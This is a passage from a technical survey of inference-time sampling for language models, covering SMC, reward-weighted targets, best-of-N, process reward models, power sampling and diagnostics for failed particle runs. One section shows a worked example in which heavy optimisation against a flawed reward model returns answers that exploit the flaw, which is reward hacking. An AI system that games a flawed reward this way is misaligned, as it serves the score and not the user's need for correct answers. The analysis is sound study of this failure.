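Where rejection fails altogether, one alternative starts with a masked output and corrects its distribution through repeated revisions. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) cut the current output at a random point, regenerate the rest with masking, and then keep either the old version or the new one at random. The probability of switching depends on how likely the model is to write each version and how likely masking is to propose it. The simplest variant regenerates the whole output and switches with probability M(new)/M(old), or always if this exceeds 1, where M is the product of the unmasked masses along an output. Every version is valid, and their distribution approaches the target as the number of steps grows. In the two-token example, this variant returns Bx 62.6% of the time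 after ten generations, close to the 60.6% for SMC with ten masked particles. In a test on SQLite, a database program, only 2 of 500 unconstrained drafts were valid. The best variant there cuts more often where the model is uncertain. After ten steps, its test files led the fuzzer to 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for masking. It also reached more branches than the variant that regenerates everything, although its outputs were further from the target distribution, as measured by KL divergence.

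## Steering by reward scores instead of pass-or-fail tests

A pass-or-fail test does not rank valid answers, but users often want the best one, such as the solution most likely to be correct. A reward model is a neural network trained to give text a graded score. Rejection sampling, SMC and best-of-N can all use such scores. Best-of-N generates N complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

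### The reward-weighted target

If r(x) is the reward of a complete output x, the usual potential is exp(βr(x)), and the target is

target(x) = p(x) × exp(βr(x)) / Z

The number β sets how strongly the target favours high-reward outputs. Each extra unit of reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e^β. When β is 0, the target is the unmodified model, and as β grows, the target concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward. If 10% of a model's answers have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the high-reward answers make up 23% of the target when β is 1, 69% when it is 3 and 94% when it is 5.

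This target is also the best trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the model. For any distribution q over outputs,

average reward under q − KL(q‖p)/β = ( log Z − KL(q‖target) ) / β

The right-hand side is largest when q is the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains a model towards the same distribution.

As with other graded scores, rejection sampling can draw exact samples from this distribution if the highest possible reward is known. In the example, this takes 6.9 drafts on average when β is 3 and 9.4 when β is 5.

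### Scores for unfinished answers

SMC needs scores before the answer is complete. Let R(s) estimate, from the prefix s, the reward the finished answer will get. It is 0 for the empty prefix and equals r(x) for a complete output x. The twist is then exp(βR(s)), and if the model is the proposal, each step multiplies the particle's weight by exp(β × the change in R). With β = 3, a step that raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the weight by 1.8, and one that lowers it to 0.3 multiplies it by 0.55. As with any twist, errors in the intermediate estimates don't change the target.

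Some methods instead score each step and define the reward as the sum of those scores, so an error in a step's score changes the target distribution itself.

### More drafts and more particles do different things

With a fixed β, adding particles brings SMC closer to the same target distribution. Best-of-N has no such target, because N determines both the amount of computation and how strongly the method favours reward. Drawing more drafts pushes its output towards the highest score the model can reach.

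A simple formula limits how far best-of-N can move from the model:

KL(best-of-N‖p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible outputs by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of N drafts then falls at rank u with density N × uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, and the average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula. It is exact if drafts never tie and an upper bound if they do. The formula gives 0.64 nats for 4 drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 5.91 for 1,000.

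A low divergence doesn't protect against a wrong reward. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct and score 0.8, 89% are wrong and score 0.2, and 1% are wrong but score 1 because of a flaw in the reward model.

| Method | Returns a correct answer | Returns an answer that exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 33% | 4% |
| Best of 16 | 70% | 15% |
| Best of 100 | 37% | 63% |
| Best of 1,000 | 0% | 100% |
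| Exact draw from the target, β = 5 | 58% | 16% |
| Exact draw from the target, β = 20 | 15% | 85% |

As the number of drafts grows, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse, because the flawed answers become likely to appear among them. A sampler that always exploited the flaw could be only 4.6 nats from the model. With β at 5, SMC approaches the figures in the fifth row however many particles it uses. SMC still follows the wrong reward, and setting β too high causes the same failure as drawing too many drafts.

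The stability comes from how the program chooses its output and doesn't require resampling. A program that generates N complete drafts and picks one with probability proportional to exp(βr) is doing importance sampling, so it also approaches the fixed target.

Whether answers improve is therefore a separate question from whether outputs follow the stated target. The four studies described below measured only whether answers improved. Earlier sections describe studies that measured whether outputs followed the target, including those by Zhao and colleagues, by Kim, Nam and Lee, and by Loula and colleagues.

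### Process reward models as particle weights

An outcome reward model scores a finished answer, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, usually with a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the step is sound. Developers train process reward models on solutions with a label for every step. The labels may come from people, from other models, or from generating many continuations of each step and checking how often they reach the right answer.

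Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, use these scores as particle weights. They treat each score as the probability that an imaginary judge accepts the step, and the target is the model's distribution given that the judge accepts every step. The potential is the product of the scores, so a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a potential of 0.36. This target is reward-weighted, with β equal to 1 and the reward equal to the sum of the logarithms of the scores. The target favours short solutions, because three steps that each score 0.9 have a product of 0.73, while ten such steps have a product of 0.35.

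The published algorithm resamples particles in proportion to the exponential of their score instead of the score itself, so it does not quite sample from this target. A particle with a score of 0.9 should get, on average, three times as many copies as one with a score of 0.3, but the exponential reduces this to 1.8 times as many. For scores between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most about 2.7. This gentler selection may help when the scores are unreliable. At the end, the algorithm returns the particle that an outcome reward model scores highest, as in best-of-N.

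Puri and colleagues also state a theorem that the weighted particles give an unbiased estimate of the target's accuracy. With normalised weights, the estimate is unbiased only in the limit of many particles, for the reason given in the section on running SMC.

### Results on mathematics problems

Puri and colleagues tested three small Qwen2.5 models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Every method generated 32 solutions per problem, except the one that generated a single answer. All methods that needed a reward model used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Weighted best-of-N adds up the rewards of solutions that reach the same answer, and beam search here ranks prefixes by their reward. Each cell gives the percentage correct on MATH500, then the number of AIME problems solved.

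| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, most probable token at each step | 54.4 / 1 | 70.0 / 3 | 79.6 / 5 |
| Majority vote | 61.0 / 2 | 79.6 / 6 | 84.0 / 4 |
| Best-of-N | 67.8 / 1 | 81.8 / 4 | 82.6 / 5 |
| Weighted best-of-N | 69.2 / 2 | 82.6 / 4 | 83.0 / 5 |
| Beam search | 76.2 / 5 | 83.0 / 4 | 86.9 / 7 |
| Particle method | 79.3 / 6 | 84.6 / 7 | 87.7 / 10 |

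On MATH500, the particle method beat best-of-N by 11.5, 2.8 and 5.1 points with the three models, and beam search by 3.1, 1.6 and 0.8. The standard error of a score near 85% on 500 problems is about 1.6 points, so the advantage over beam search is small, though it appears with all three models. The differences on AIME are one to five problems.

Every method produced the same number of solutions, but their running times may have differed. The reward model has 7 billion parameters, more than four times as many as either of the two smaller generators, and the particle method has to stop after every step to score the particles. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that running a reward model often adds a lot of delay.

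A variant of beam search that explores several separate branches needed 32 solutions on Llama-3.2-1B and 128 on Llama-3.1-8B to match the particle method with eight. On 100 MATH500 problems, dividing the particles into independent groups of 16 generally did better than keeping them in one large set.

The method also led on two other benchmarks, with Llama-3.1-8B and the same mathematics reward model. On 150 questions about company finances, it scored 70.3% with eight particles, compared with 68.0% for best-of-N and 67.3% for beam search. On 325 chemistry questions, it scored 84.2% with 32 particles, compared with 80.9% for best-of-N and 80.5% for beam search.

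### Using the model's own probability as the reward

A program can also steer without a reward model by using the logarithm of p(x) as the reward. The target is then proportional to p(x)^α, where α = β + 1. Sampling from this sharpened distribution, called power sampling, favours complete outputs that already have high probability under the model.

Sharpening the distribution over whole outputs is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model starts with A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. A has ten equally likely continuations and B has only one. When α is 2, each output's probability is squared, so the single output that starts with B gets 0.45², or 0.2025, while the ten that start with A get a total of 10 × 0.055², or 0.03025. After normalizing, the sharpened distribution starts with B 87% of the time. Sampling at the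 corresponding temperature of 1/2 starts with B only 40% of the time, because it ignores how A's probability is later split among ten continuations. As with token masking, importance weights can correct the difference.

Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, changed two parts of Power-SMC, an earlier SMC method for this target. The first is the resampling scheme. Ordinary resampling makes all the weights equal, while Chopthin only limits the largest weight to 5.83 times the smallest. It randomly drops some of the lightest particles and raises the weights of the survivors, splits the heaviest particles into copies that share their weight, and leaves the rest unchanged. As with ordinary resampling, the target stays the same.

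The second change is in how the method chooses its answer. Power-SMC draws one particle according to its weight. The new method merges identical outputs so that each counts once, groups those with equivalent answers, and returns the answer from the largest group. For code, it groups programs that behave alike on test inputs written by the model. Ahmadi and colleagues state that the result is a consensus answer, not a sample from the sharpened distribution.

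The comparison covered three models and five benchmarks. The table shows percentages for MATH500, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (164 short programming tasks), in that order.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 65.0 / 20.7 / 20.7 | 50.8 / 30.3 / 28.0 | 82.0 / 39.9 / 63.4 |
| Power-SMC | 77.0 / 30.3 / 58.5 | 74.2 / 29.3 / 73.2 | 79.0 / 29.8 / 71.3 |
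| Chopthin with voting | 81.4 / 33.8 / 61.6 | 76.0 / 30.3 / 76.8 | 81.8 / 40.4 / 70.7 |

Both SMC methods used 32 particles and the same settings, so they used nearly the same amount of computation. Chopthin with voting equalled or beat Power-SMC in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and scored 2.5 points higher on average. Voting with ordinary resampling gained 1.6 points on average, and chopthin with a draw by weight instead of a vote gained 0.6.

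Chopthin had a clearer effect on the share of problems with at least one correct particle, which rose in 13 of the 15 combinations. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, it rose from 84.6% to 87.0%. Drawing a particle by weight often failed to pick the extra correct answers, because the weights measure the model's probability and not whether the reasoning is right.

The new method's largest gain over Power-SMC was 10.6 points, for Qwen3-4B on GPQA. But it beat a single ordinary sample from that model by only 0.5 points, because Power-SMC had scored about ten points below the ordinary sample. Qwen3-4B, which had already been through post-training, improved clearly only on HumanEval. The two Qwen2.5 models, which had not, improved much more. The main comparison also lacks a majority vote over 32 independent drafts, which would show how much of the gain requires particles.

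### Combining rewards with look-ahead

*Sampling for Quality* (2026) combines rewards with sharpening and adds a way to revise poor particles, all without training the generator. It uses sixteen particles, which grow in blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and science or 64 for code. After each resampling, the program proposes a new last block for each copied particle with a low reward. It generates two short continuations from both the old and new versions to estimate how well each is likely to turn out, then keeps one version at random, with a probability that depends on these estimates. The Markov chain in the previous section chose between old and new outputs in much the same way.

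Process reward models supply the scores for mathematics and science. For code, the score comes from unit tests, plus a smaller reward for correct syntax. Each cell gives MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond percentages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 49.8 / 32.9 / 27.8 | 49.6 / 32.9 / 27.8 | 36.2 / 41.5 / 33.3 |
| Best-of-N | 65.0 / 60.9 / 28.2 | 68.4 / 51.2 / 34.3 | 42.0 / 43.3 / 33.8 |
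| SMC with rewards | 71.0 / 78.7 / 32.3 | 75.6 / 75.0 / 38.4 | 51.6 / 62.8 / 38.8 |
| SMC with rewards and revisions | 79.0 / 87.8 / 38.4 | 78.2 / 85.4 / 42.4 | 60.4 / 78.1 / 42.4 |

The revisions added 2.6 to 8.8 points in mathematics, 9.1 to 15.3 in code and 3.6 to 6.1 in science. The two SMC versions used the same rewards and number of particles, but the full method also generated the revisions and trial continuations, so the table does not compare them at equal computation.

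A separate test on 82 HumanEval tasks compared the methods by total tokens. Best-of-N and SMC with rewards both levelled off at 73%, while the full method reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per task. This supports the claim that extra tokens help more when used for revisions than for additional particles. It is weak evidence of SMC's advantage over best-of-N, because best-of-N ranked its drafts by the model's own probability, without using the unit tests. The natural baseline for code would be rejection sampling with the same tests. If the reward also used the tests that grade the benchmark, the comparison would be even more one-sided.

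The full method also has no single target distribution. Its SMC weights target the low-temperature model multiplied by the rewards, while its revisions target p(x)^α multiplied by the rewards. Adding particles therefore does not necessarily bring it closer to either distribution.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

Tasks such as writing a medical reply or producing an engineering drawing have no single correct answer, and a suitable reward model may not exist. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with the model's confidence, measured by the entropy of the next-token distribution. Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. Every 128 tokens, the method gives higher weights to particles with lower recent entropy.

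Giannone and colleagues loosely describe the target as p(x) multiplied by exp(−λ × total entropy), which treats low entropy as the reward, though they call this interpretation heuristic. In practice, the program takes each particle's entropy, subtracts the average over the current particles, and divides by their standard deviation, so a particle's weight depends on the others. As a result, tiny differences in entropy can affect the weights as much as large ones, and λ has no fixed value.

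They first tested the method on mathematics, where they could check the results, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from 2024, 2025 and 2026. With 16 particles, solutions were correct 22.8% of the time on average for the 2024 problems, 8.3% for 2025 and 14.7% for 2026. With 16 independent samples, the figures were 17.0%, 4.9% and 5.6%. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points, but each year's test had only seven or eight problems. Results also varied widely over the ten runs, from 4.9% to 26.3% for the particle method on the 2026 problems.

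On 100 difficult health questions, a 4-billion-parameter medical model wrote the replies and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family graded them against expert criteria. The particle method with 16 particles scored 0.411, 8.7% above the average independent reply. Choosing the most confident of several complete replies scored 1.5% lower than picking one at random, since a confident reply can still leave out something the criteria require.

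Confidence worked better for choosing among complete designs. A model that turns images into computer-aided design code produced up to 128 independent drafts per image, and the program chose one using the model's entropy near the end of each draft. On a set of designs unlike the training data, the average overlap with the correct shape rose from 0.41 to 0.45. The best of the 128 drafts for each image averaged 0.83, so choosing by entropy missed most of the possible improvement.

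A third method gives a second copy of the model extra information and favours particles on which the two copies agree. For the health questions, this information was the grading criteria. With eight particles, the method scored 4.8% above the average independent reply, and 26.5% above it on questions that needed complex responses. The independent replies were generated without the criteria, so these gains include the effect of the extra information as well as any benefit from resampling.

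## How particle methods fail and how to detect it

An SMC run can return fluent, valid text from a distribution far from its target, so reading the output is not enough to detect the error. Four failures are common: one particle ends up with nearly all the weight, all the particles descend from the same early prefix, every particle breaks the constraint, or misleading early scores remove prefixes that would have succeeded.

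### Nearly all the weight on one particle

If one of ten particles has 91% of the weight and the other nine have 1% each, the output will most likely come from that one particle. A low effective sample size, here 1.2, indicates this problem. The program has to record it before resampling, which makes the weights equal again. In this case, resampling with ten independent draws would leave an average of 1.9 distinct particles but raise the effective sample size from 1.2 to 10.

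The timing of the drop in effective sample size also helps identify its cause. If the effective sample size is low at every step, the proposal is probably far from the target. If it falls only at the end, the final potential is inconsistent with the scores that guided the run, and no later step can correct the mismatch.

But a high effective sample size does not mean that a run went well. When all ten masked particles in the two-token example start with A, the effective sample size is 10, although the likelier output is missing. When nine start with A and one starts with B, the B particle has 91% of the weight and each A particle has 1%. The effective sample size is then 1.2, yet the run returns Bx 91% of the time, which matches the target. The measure compares the particles only with each other, so it cannot detect an output that is missing from all of them.

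### Lost ancestry

Resampling with independent draws drops some particles by chance even when all are equally good. With N equal weights, the expected number of distinct particles left after one round is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ)

which is 6.5 for ten particles. After a second round, the ten particles descend from an average of 4.9 of the originals, and after about 17 rounds they all descend from one. The effective sample size is 10 after every round.

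Particles with a common ancestor share its opening, even if their later text differs. This does no harm if the opening has little effect on the rest, as in the earlier example with ten independent checks. But if all the particles share an opening that later turns out to be a mistake, no particle with a different opening is left to replace them. To detect this loss of variety, a program can number the particles at the start, copy each number along with its particle, and count the distinct numbers at the end.

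In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) counted the original particles that still had descendants at the end of a run, using diffusion language models that fill in several positions at a time. They ran 16 particles, weighted them by the model's confidence, and decided after every block of 32 tokens whether to resample. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the final particles descended from an average of 5.2 of the original 16 with LLaDA-1.5, and from 1.1 with Dream-7B.

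They then raised any weight below 1/16 of the largest to that level before resampling, and replaced ordinary resampling with Chopthin, described in the previous section. The number of surviving ancestors rose to 10.0 and 4.4. The share of problems with at least one correct particle rose from 90.8% to 94.2% for LLaDA-1.5 and from 78.5% to 89.9% for Dream-7B. This share rose in all 12 combinations of model, guidance and benchmark. The accuracy of the chosen answer rose in 11 of them, but the confidence interval for the change included zero in six of the 12.

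Raising the low weights changes the target. At one block boundary it could shift up to 48% of the total weight, though the measured shifts were about a tenth of that.

Systematic resampling, which makes the random draws less variable, helped less on its own. With LLaDA-1.5, it left 6.2 ancestors instead of 5.2, but the share of problems with a correct particle stayed at 90.8%. It still drops many particles when the weights are unequal. A particle with a quarter of the average weight is dropped three times in four. Ahmadi and colleagues found in their earlier work on power sampling with ordinary language models that 32 particles ended as an average of 13.0 distinct texts with systematic resampling and 15.2 with Chopthin.

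Resampling less often also preserves ancestors. Wang and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size is low, so they keep all the particles through the opening chunks of a piece, when the score is still uninformative.

### When every particle breaks the constraint

If all the weights reach zero, the program has nothing to return, so this failure is easy to notice. The program should record the step at which it happens. If runs fail at different steps, the constraint is probably just hard for the model to satisfy, and masking or more particles should help. If every run fails at the same step however many particles it uses, the checker may be rejecting prefixes it should accept. A user can test this by scoring every prefix of a few valid outputs and confirming that none scores zero.

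A failed run gives an estimate Ẑ of zero, and any average of Ẑ must include these zeros. In the two-token example with the unmodified model and ten particles, 35% of runs fail. Ẑ averages 0.099 over all runs, which is the true Z, but 0.153 over only the successful runs.

### Early scores that mislead

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* examines what happens when process reward models are overconfident early in a solution. For 128 problems from MATH500, it compares the reward model's scores for solutions cut off at 1,000 tokens with estimates of how often they would end in a correct answer. The scores were consistently too high. They also differed more between particles than the early evidence justified, so resampling copied a few particles and dropped the rest. On the 2025 AIME problems, accuracy rose with the effective sample size.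 This correlation does not prove that uneven weights caused the errors, but the paper also tests a remedy.

The remedy, called entropic annealing, flattens the weights when they are uneven early in a run. At step t of T, the program makes each weight proportional to exp(score / temperature), where

temperature = (N / effective sample size) × (1 − t/T)

If two particles' scores differ by 3, one has 20 times the other's weight at a temperature of 1, but only 2.1 times at a temperature of 4. If used for the whole run, the formula would lower the temperature to zero at the end, putting nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring particle. The experiments avoid this by using the formula only in the first half of a run and only when the effective sample size is at most N/2, which keeps the temperature at 1 or above.

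Anyone who copies this rule should check the scale of the scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the weights before flattening differ by a factor of at most 2.7, so the effective sample size cannot fall below 0.78N and the rule never takes effect. This limit does not apply to log-odds scores, because they are unbounded.

An optional addition generates one more step for each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by the reward model's score for that step, then discards the step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, averaged over budgets from 2 to 32 particles.

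| Model | Standard particle method | With annealing | With annealing and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 / 4.5 | 11.2 / 7.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 / 19.8 | 21.0 / 25.1 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.2 / 16.4 | 11.4 / 18.4 | 13.5 / 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4 / 18.6 | 25.0 / 20.8 | 25.6 / 23.0 |

Annealing raised accuracy in six of the eight cases, and the average gain across all eight was 2.2 points. Each exam has only 30 problems, so individual differences are unreliable even though each figure averages five runs. The advantage appears greatest with large budgets, although the paper describes it as greatest with small ones. The mean gain is 3.9 points in averages that favour large budgets and 0.3 in those that favour small ones. This makes sense because flatter weights can preserve alternatives only if the particle set is large enough to hold them.

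Annealing cannot correct a reward model that is wrong throughout. It also changes the target unless the program corrects for the flattening. To preserve the target, a program can resample in proportion to the square root of each particle's weight and give each copy that square root as its new weight. The expected total weight of a particle's copies then equals the particle's original weight, up to a factor common to all particles.

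### What theory guarantees

Importance sampling needs a number of draws exponential in KL(target‖proposal) (Chatterjee and Diaconis), and this divergence usually grows with the length of the text. If each token adds 0.1 nats on average, a text of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws. SMC can avoid this exponential growth because it reweights and resamples the particles during generation.

Golowich and colleagues prove that it does so under two conditions, with the model as proposal:

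- No single step raises the chance of success, Φ*, by more than a factor C.
- At every step, the intermediate target resembles the final target's distribution over prefixes. They measure the difference with the χ² divergence D, which is the average, under the final target, of the ratio between the two probabilities, minus 1. It is zero when they are identical.

For an output of H steps, the total variation distance between SMC's output and the target is then at most

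√(C/N) × (H + the sum of √D over the steps before the last)

Earlier theory required the scores to be close to Φ* for every prefix, whereas D is an average. The bound is far too loose for choosing N. With 100 steps, C = 2 and perfect scores, it takes two million particles to guarantee an error below 0.1. The bound is still useful because it shows that, when C and D stay bounded, the number of particles needed grows no faster than the square of the length.

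The H term in the formula remains even when the scores are perfect, and one of the paper's examples shows that some term like it is necessary. In the example, a model writes random bits and every 1 doubles the potential, so under the target each bit is a 1 with probability 2/3. Ten particles with perfect scores and resampling at every step produce a 1 only 65.1% of the time. Over 1,000 bits, that is about 651 ones instead of 667, a shift of one standard deviation.

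The variant with added rejection, described earlier for pass-or-fail checks, removes the competition between particles that causes this error. With graded scores, it keeps an extended particle with probability ψ(new prefix) / (η × ψ(old prefix)), where η must be at least the largest factor by which the score can rise in one step. With perfect scores, even a single particle is an exact draw. The method generates on the order of η × N × H steps, compared with N × H for ordinary SMC.

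With imperfect scores, any method that decides which prefixes to keep without using scores from later steps needs N to grow as H grows. Golowich and colleagues prove that about log H / (4 log log H) particles are not enough in the worst case, even if every score is within a factor of about 20 of Φ* and C is 2. With that few particles, some set of outputs can have a probability of at least one half under the target and close to zero under the sampler. This lower bound is tiny for any realistic length, less than two particles for a million steps, so the result matters mainly as evidence that looking ahead can help. It is an open question how many particles are necessary between this bound and the upper bound.

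The experiments use Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt as the base distribution and the same model with another prompt as the target, so exact samples are easy to draw and Φ* is easy to compute. Across 50 versions of this task with 32 particles, SMC's error was larger when the intermediate targets were further from the correct ones, as the theory predicts, and when the two prompts' distributions differed more. SMC's average error fell as N rose from 2 to 128.

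On mathematics problems, answer accuracy could improve while sampling accuracy got worse. SMC with 32 particles did at least as well as best-of-N on the vast majority of the MATH500 problems, with 100 trials of each. But when Golowich and colleagues sharpened the reward model's scores on ten of the problems, answer accuracy often rose while the χ² divergence got worse. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions but also lose some kinds of correct ones. The theory can therefore guide someone who needs samples from the target distribution, but it is a poor guide to finding a single right answer.

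### Backtracking instead of resampling

A program that follows a single text has no other particles to switch to, and small errors in its scores build up. Suppose a text should have equal proportions of the letters a and b, and the scores are 10% too high for any prefix that ends in a. A program that draws from the twisted proposal and ignores the weights writes an a 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters, it writes about 210 a's instead of 200, again a shift of about one standard deviation.

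Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, correct such errors by letting the program delete tokens. Their method, VGB, takes a random walk over prefixes. From a prefix s, its possible moves have these relative probabilities:

- append the token v: p(v | s) × ψ(sv)
- delete the last token: ψ(s)

The program also stays where it is half of the time, which the proof requires. In the long run, it visits complete outputs in proportion to p(x)Φ(x). This holds whatever scores the shorter prefixes have, as long as no prefix of a valid output scores zero. In the two-token example with a pass-or-fail checker, 99% of the program's moves from A delete it, because the only alternative has a relative probability of 0.01. Only 53% of its moves from B delete B, so it visits Bx ten times as often as Ax.

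The walk has to run long enough for this to hold. To save time, Rohatgi and colleagues stop it at the first complete output in their experiments. In the two-token example, stopping there would return Bx 84% of the time, which is closer to the correct 91% than masking gets but still biased.

The table compares the guarantees for VGB with those that Golowich and colleagues prove for SMC. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

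| Assumption about the scores | VGB | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Within a constant factor of Φ* for every prefix | H³ steps in sequence, or H² with a modified walk; the error falls exponentially with more steps | H particles and an added round of rejection; the error falls exponentially with more particles |
| Accurate only on average under the target | H⁵ steps; the guarantee is only that most of the target's outputs do not become much too rare | H² particles; the output is close to the target in total variation |

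The SMC results also require the limit C on how much one step can raise Φ*. VGB can avoid this requirement by scoring every possible next token, which is slow if each score takes long to compute. The larger practical difference is that SMC extends all its particles in parallel and finishes in about H rounds, whereas VGB must run its steps one at a time.

Backtracking with VGB can still improve on token masking. Rohatgi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B to generate 32-token sentences without the letter "e". They gave each valid prefix a score that rose as fewer tokens remained. Across a broad range of settings for this score, GPT-4o-mini judged the sentences from VGB more coherent than those from masking, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability. The improvement generally took extra computation.

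### A checking procedure

The following checks use the same few prompts, including some hard ones.

1. Run the sampler at least ten times on each prompt and compare the values of Ẑ. Golowich and colleagues prove that the output's total variation distance from the target is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z|, divided by 2Z. For ten masked particles in the two-token example, this limit is 0.31 and the actual distance is 0.30. Z is usually unknown, but the average of Ẑ over the runs can stand in for it. If the runs disagree, their outputs are still useful. Choosing one with probability proportional to its run's Ẑ brings the result closer to the target. With five masked runs of ten particles, this raises the share of Bx from 60.6% to 88.6%.

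2. Multiply N by four and repeat. The average of log Ẑ should rise towards log Z and the spread should shrink. A reasonable N is one beyond which neither these figures nor the quality of the outputs changes much. It depends on the task: in the experiments of Loula and colleagues, going from 5 to 50 particles barely changed accuracy on SQL but nearly doubled it in goal inference. Chan and colleagues also found that better approximations from more particles can improve the accuracy of combined models.

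3. Where Z is large enough, compare the results with rejection sampling. If Z is 0.01, then 2,000 drafts give about 20 valid outputs and an estimate of Z with a standard error of about 22%. Compare this estimate with Ẑ, and compare simple features of the two sets of outputs, such as their length or first word. If Z is too small, a shorter or looser version of the task may still allow the comparison.

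4. If an exact sample is available, calculate the two bounds on log Z from Zhao and colleagues, whose gap limits how far the sampler can be from the target. The lower bound is the average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs. For the upper bound, make the exact sample one of the N particles, keep it through every round of resampling, let the others run as usual, and again average log Ẑ. Both are averages, so estimates from a few runs can be off.

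The table shows these bounds with ten particles for three of the twists tried earlier on the two-token example. The true log Z is −2.31, and Bx has probability 90.9% under the target.

| Scores for A and B | Returns Bx | Lower bound on log Z | Upper bound on log Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.5 (rough estimate) | 89.3% | −2.35 | −2.28 |
| 1 and 1 (pass-or-fail checker) | 60.6% | −2.91 | −1.93 |
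| 0.9 and 0.01 (reversed) | 1.2% | −4.63 | 1.39 |

The reversed scores would probably pass the first two checks. There is an 88% chance that ten runs contain no B. Every run then gives a Ẑ of 0.009 and an effective sample size of 10, so the runs agree on a value 11 times too small. Using 40 particles raises the share of Bx only to about 5%. But about ten of 100 unconstrained drafts would be valid, whereas a Ẑ of 0.009 implies about one, and most of the valid ones would be Bx. Placing a single Bx among the particles would raise Ẑ from 0.009 to 7.3.
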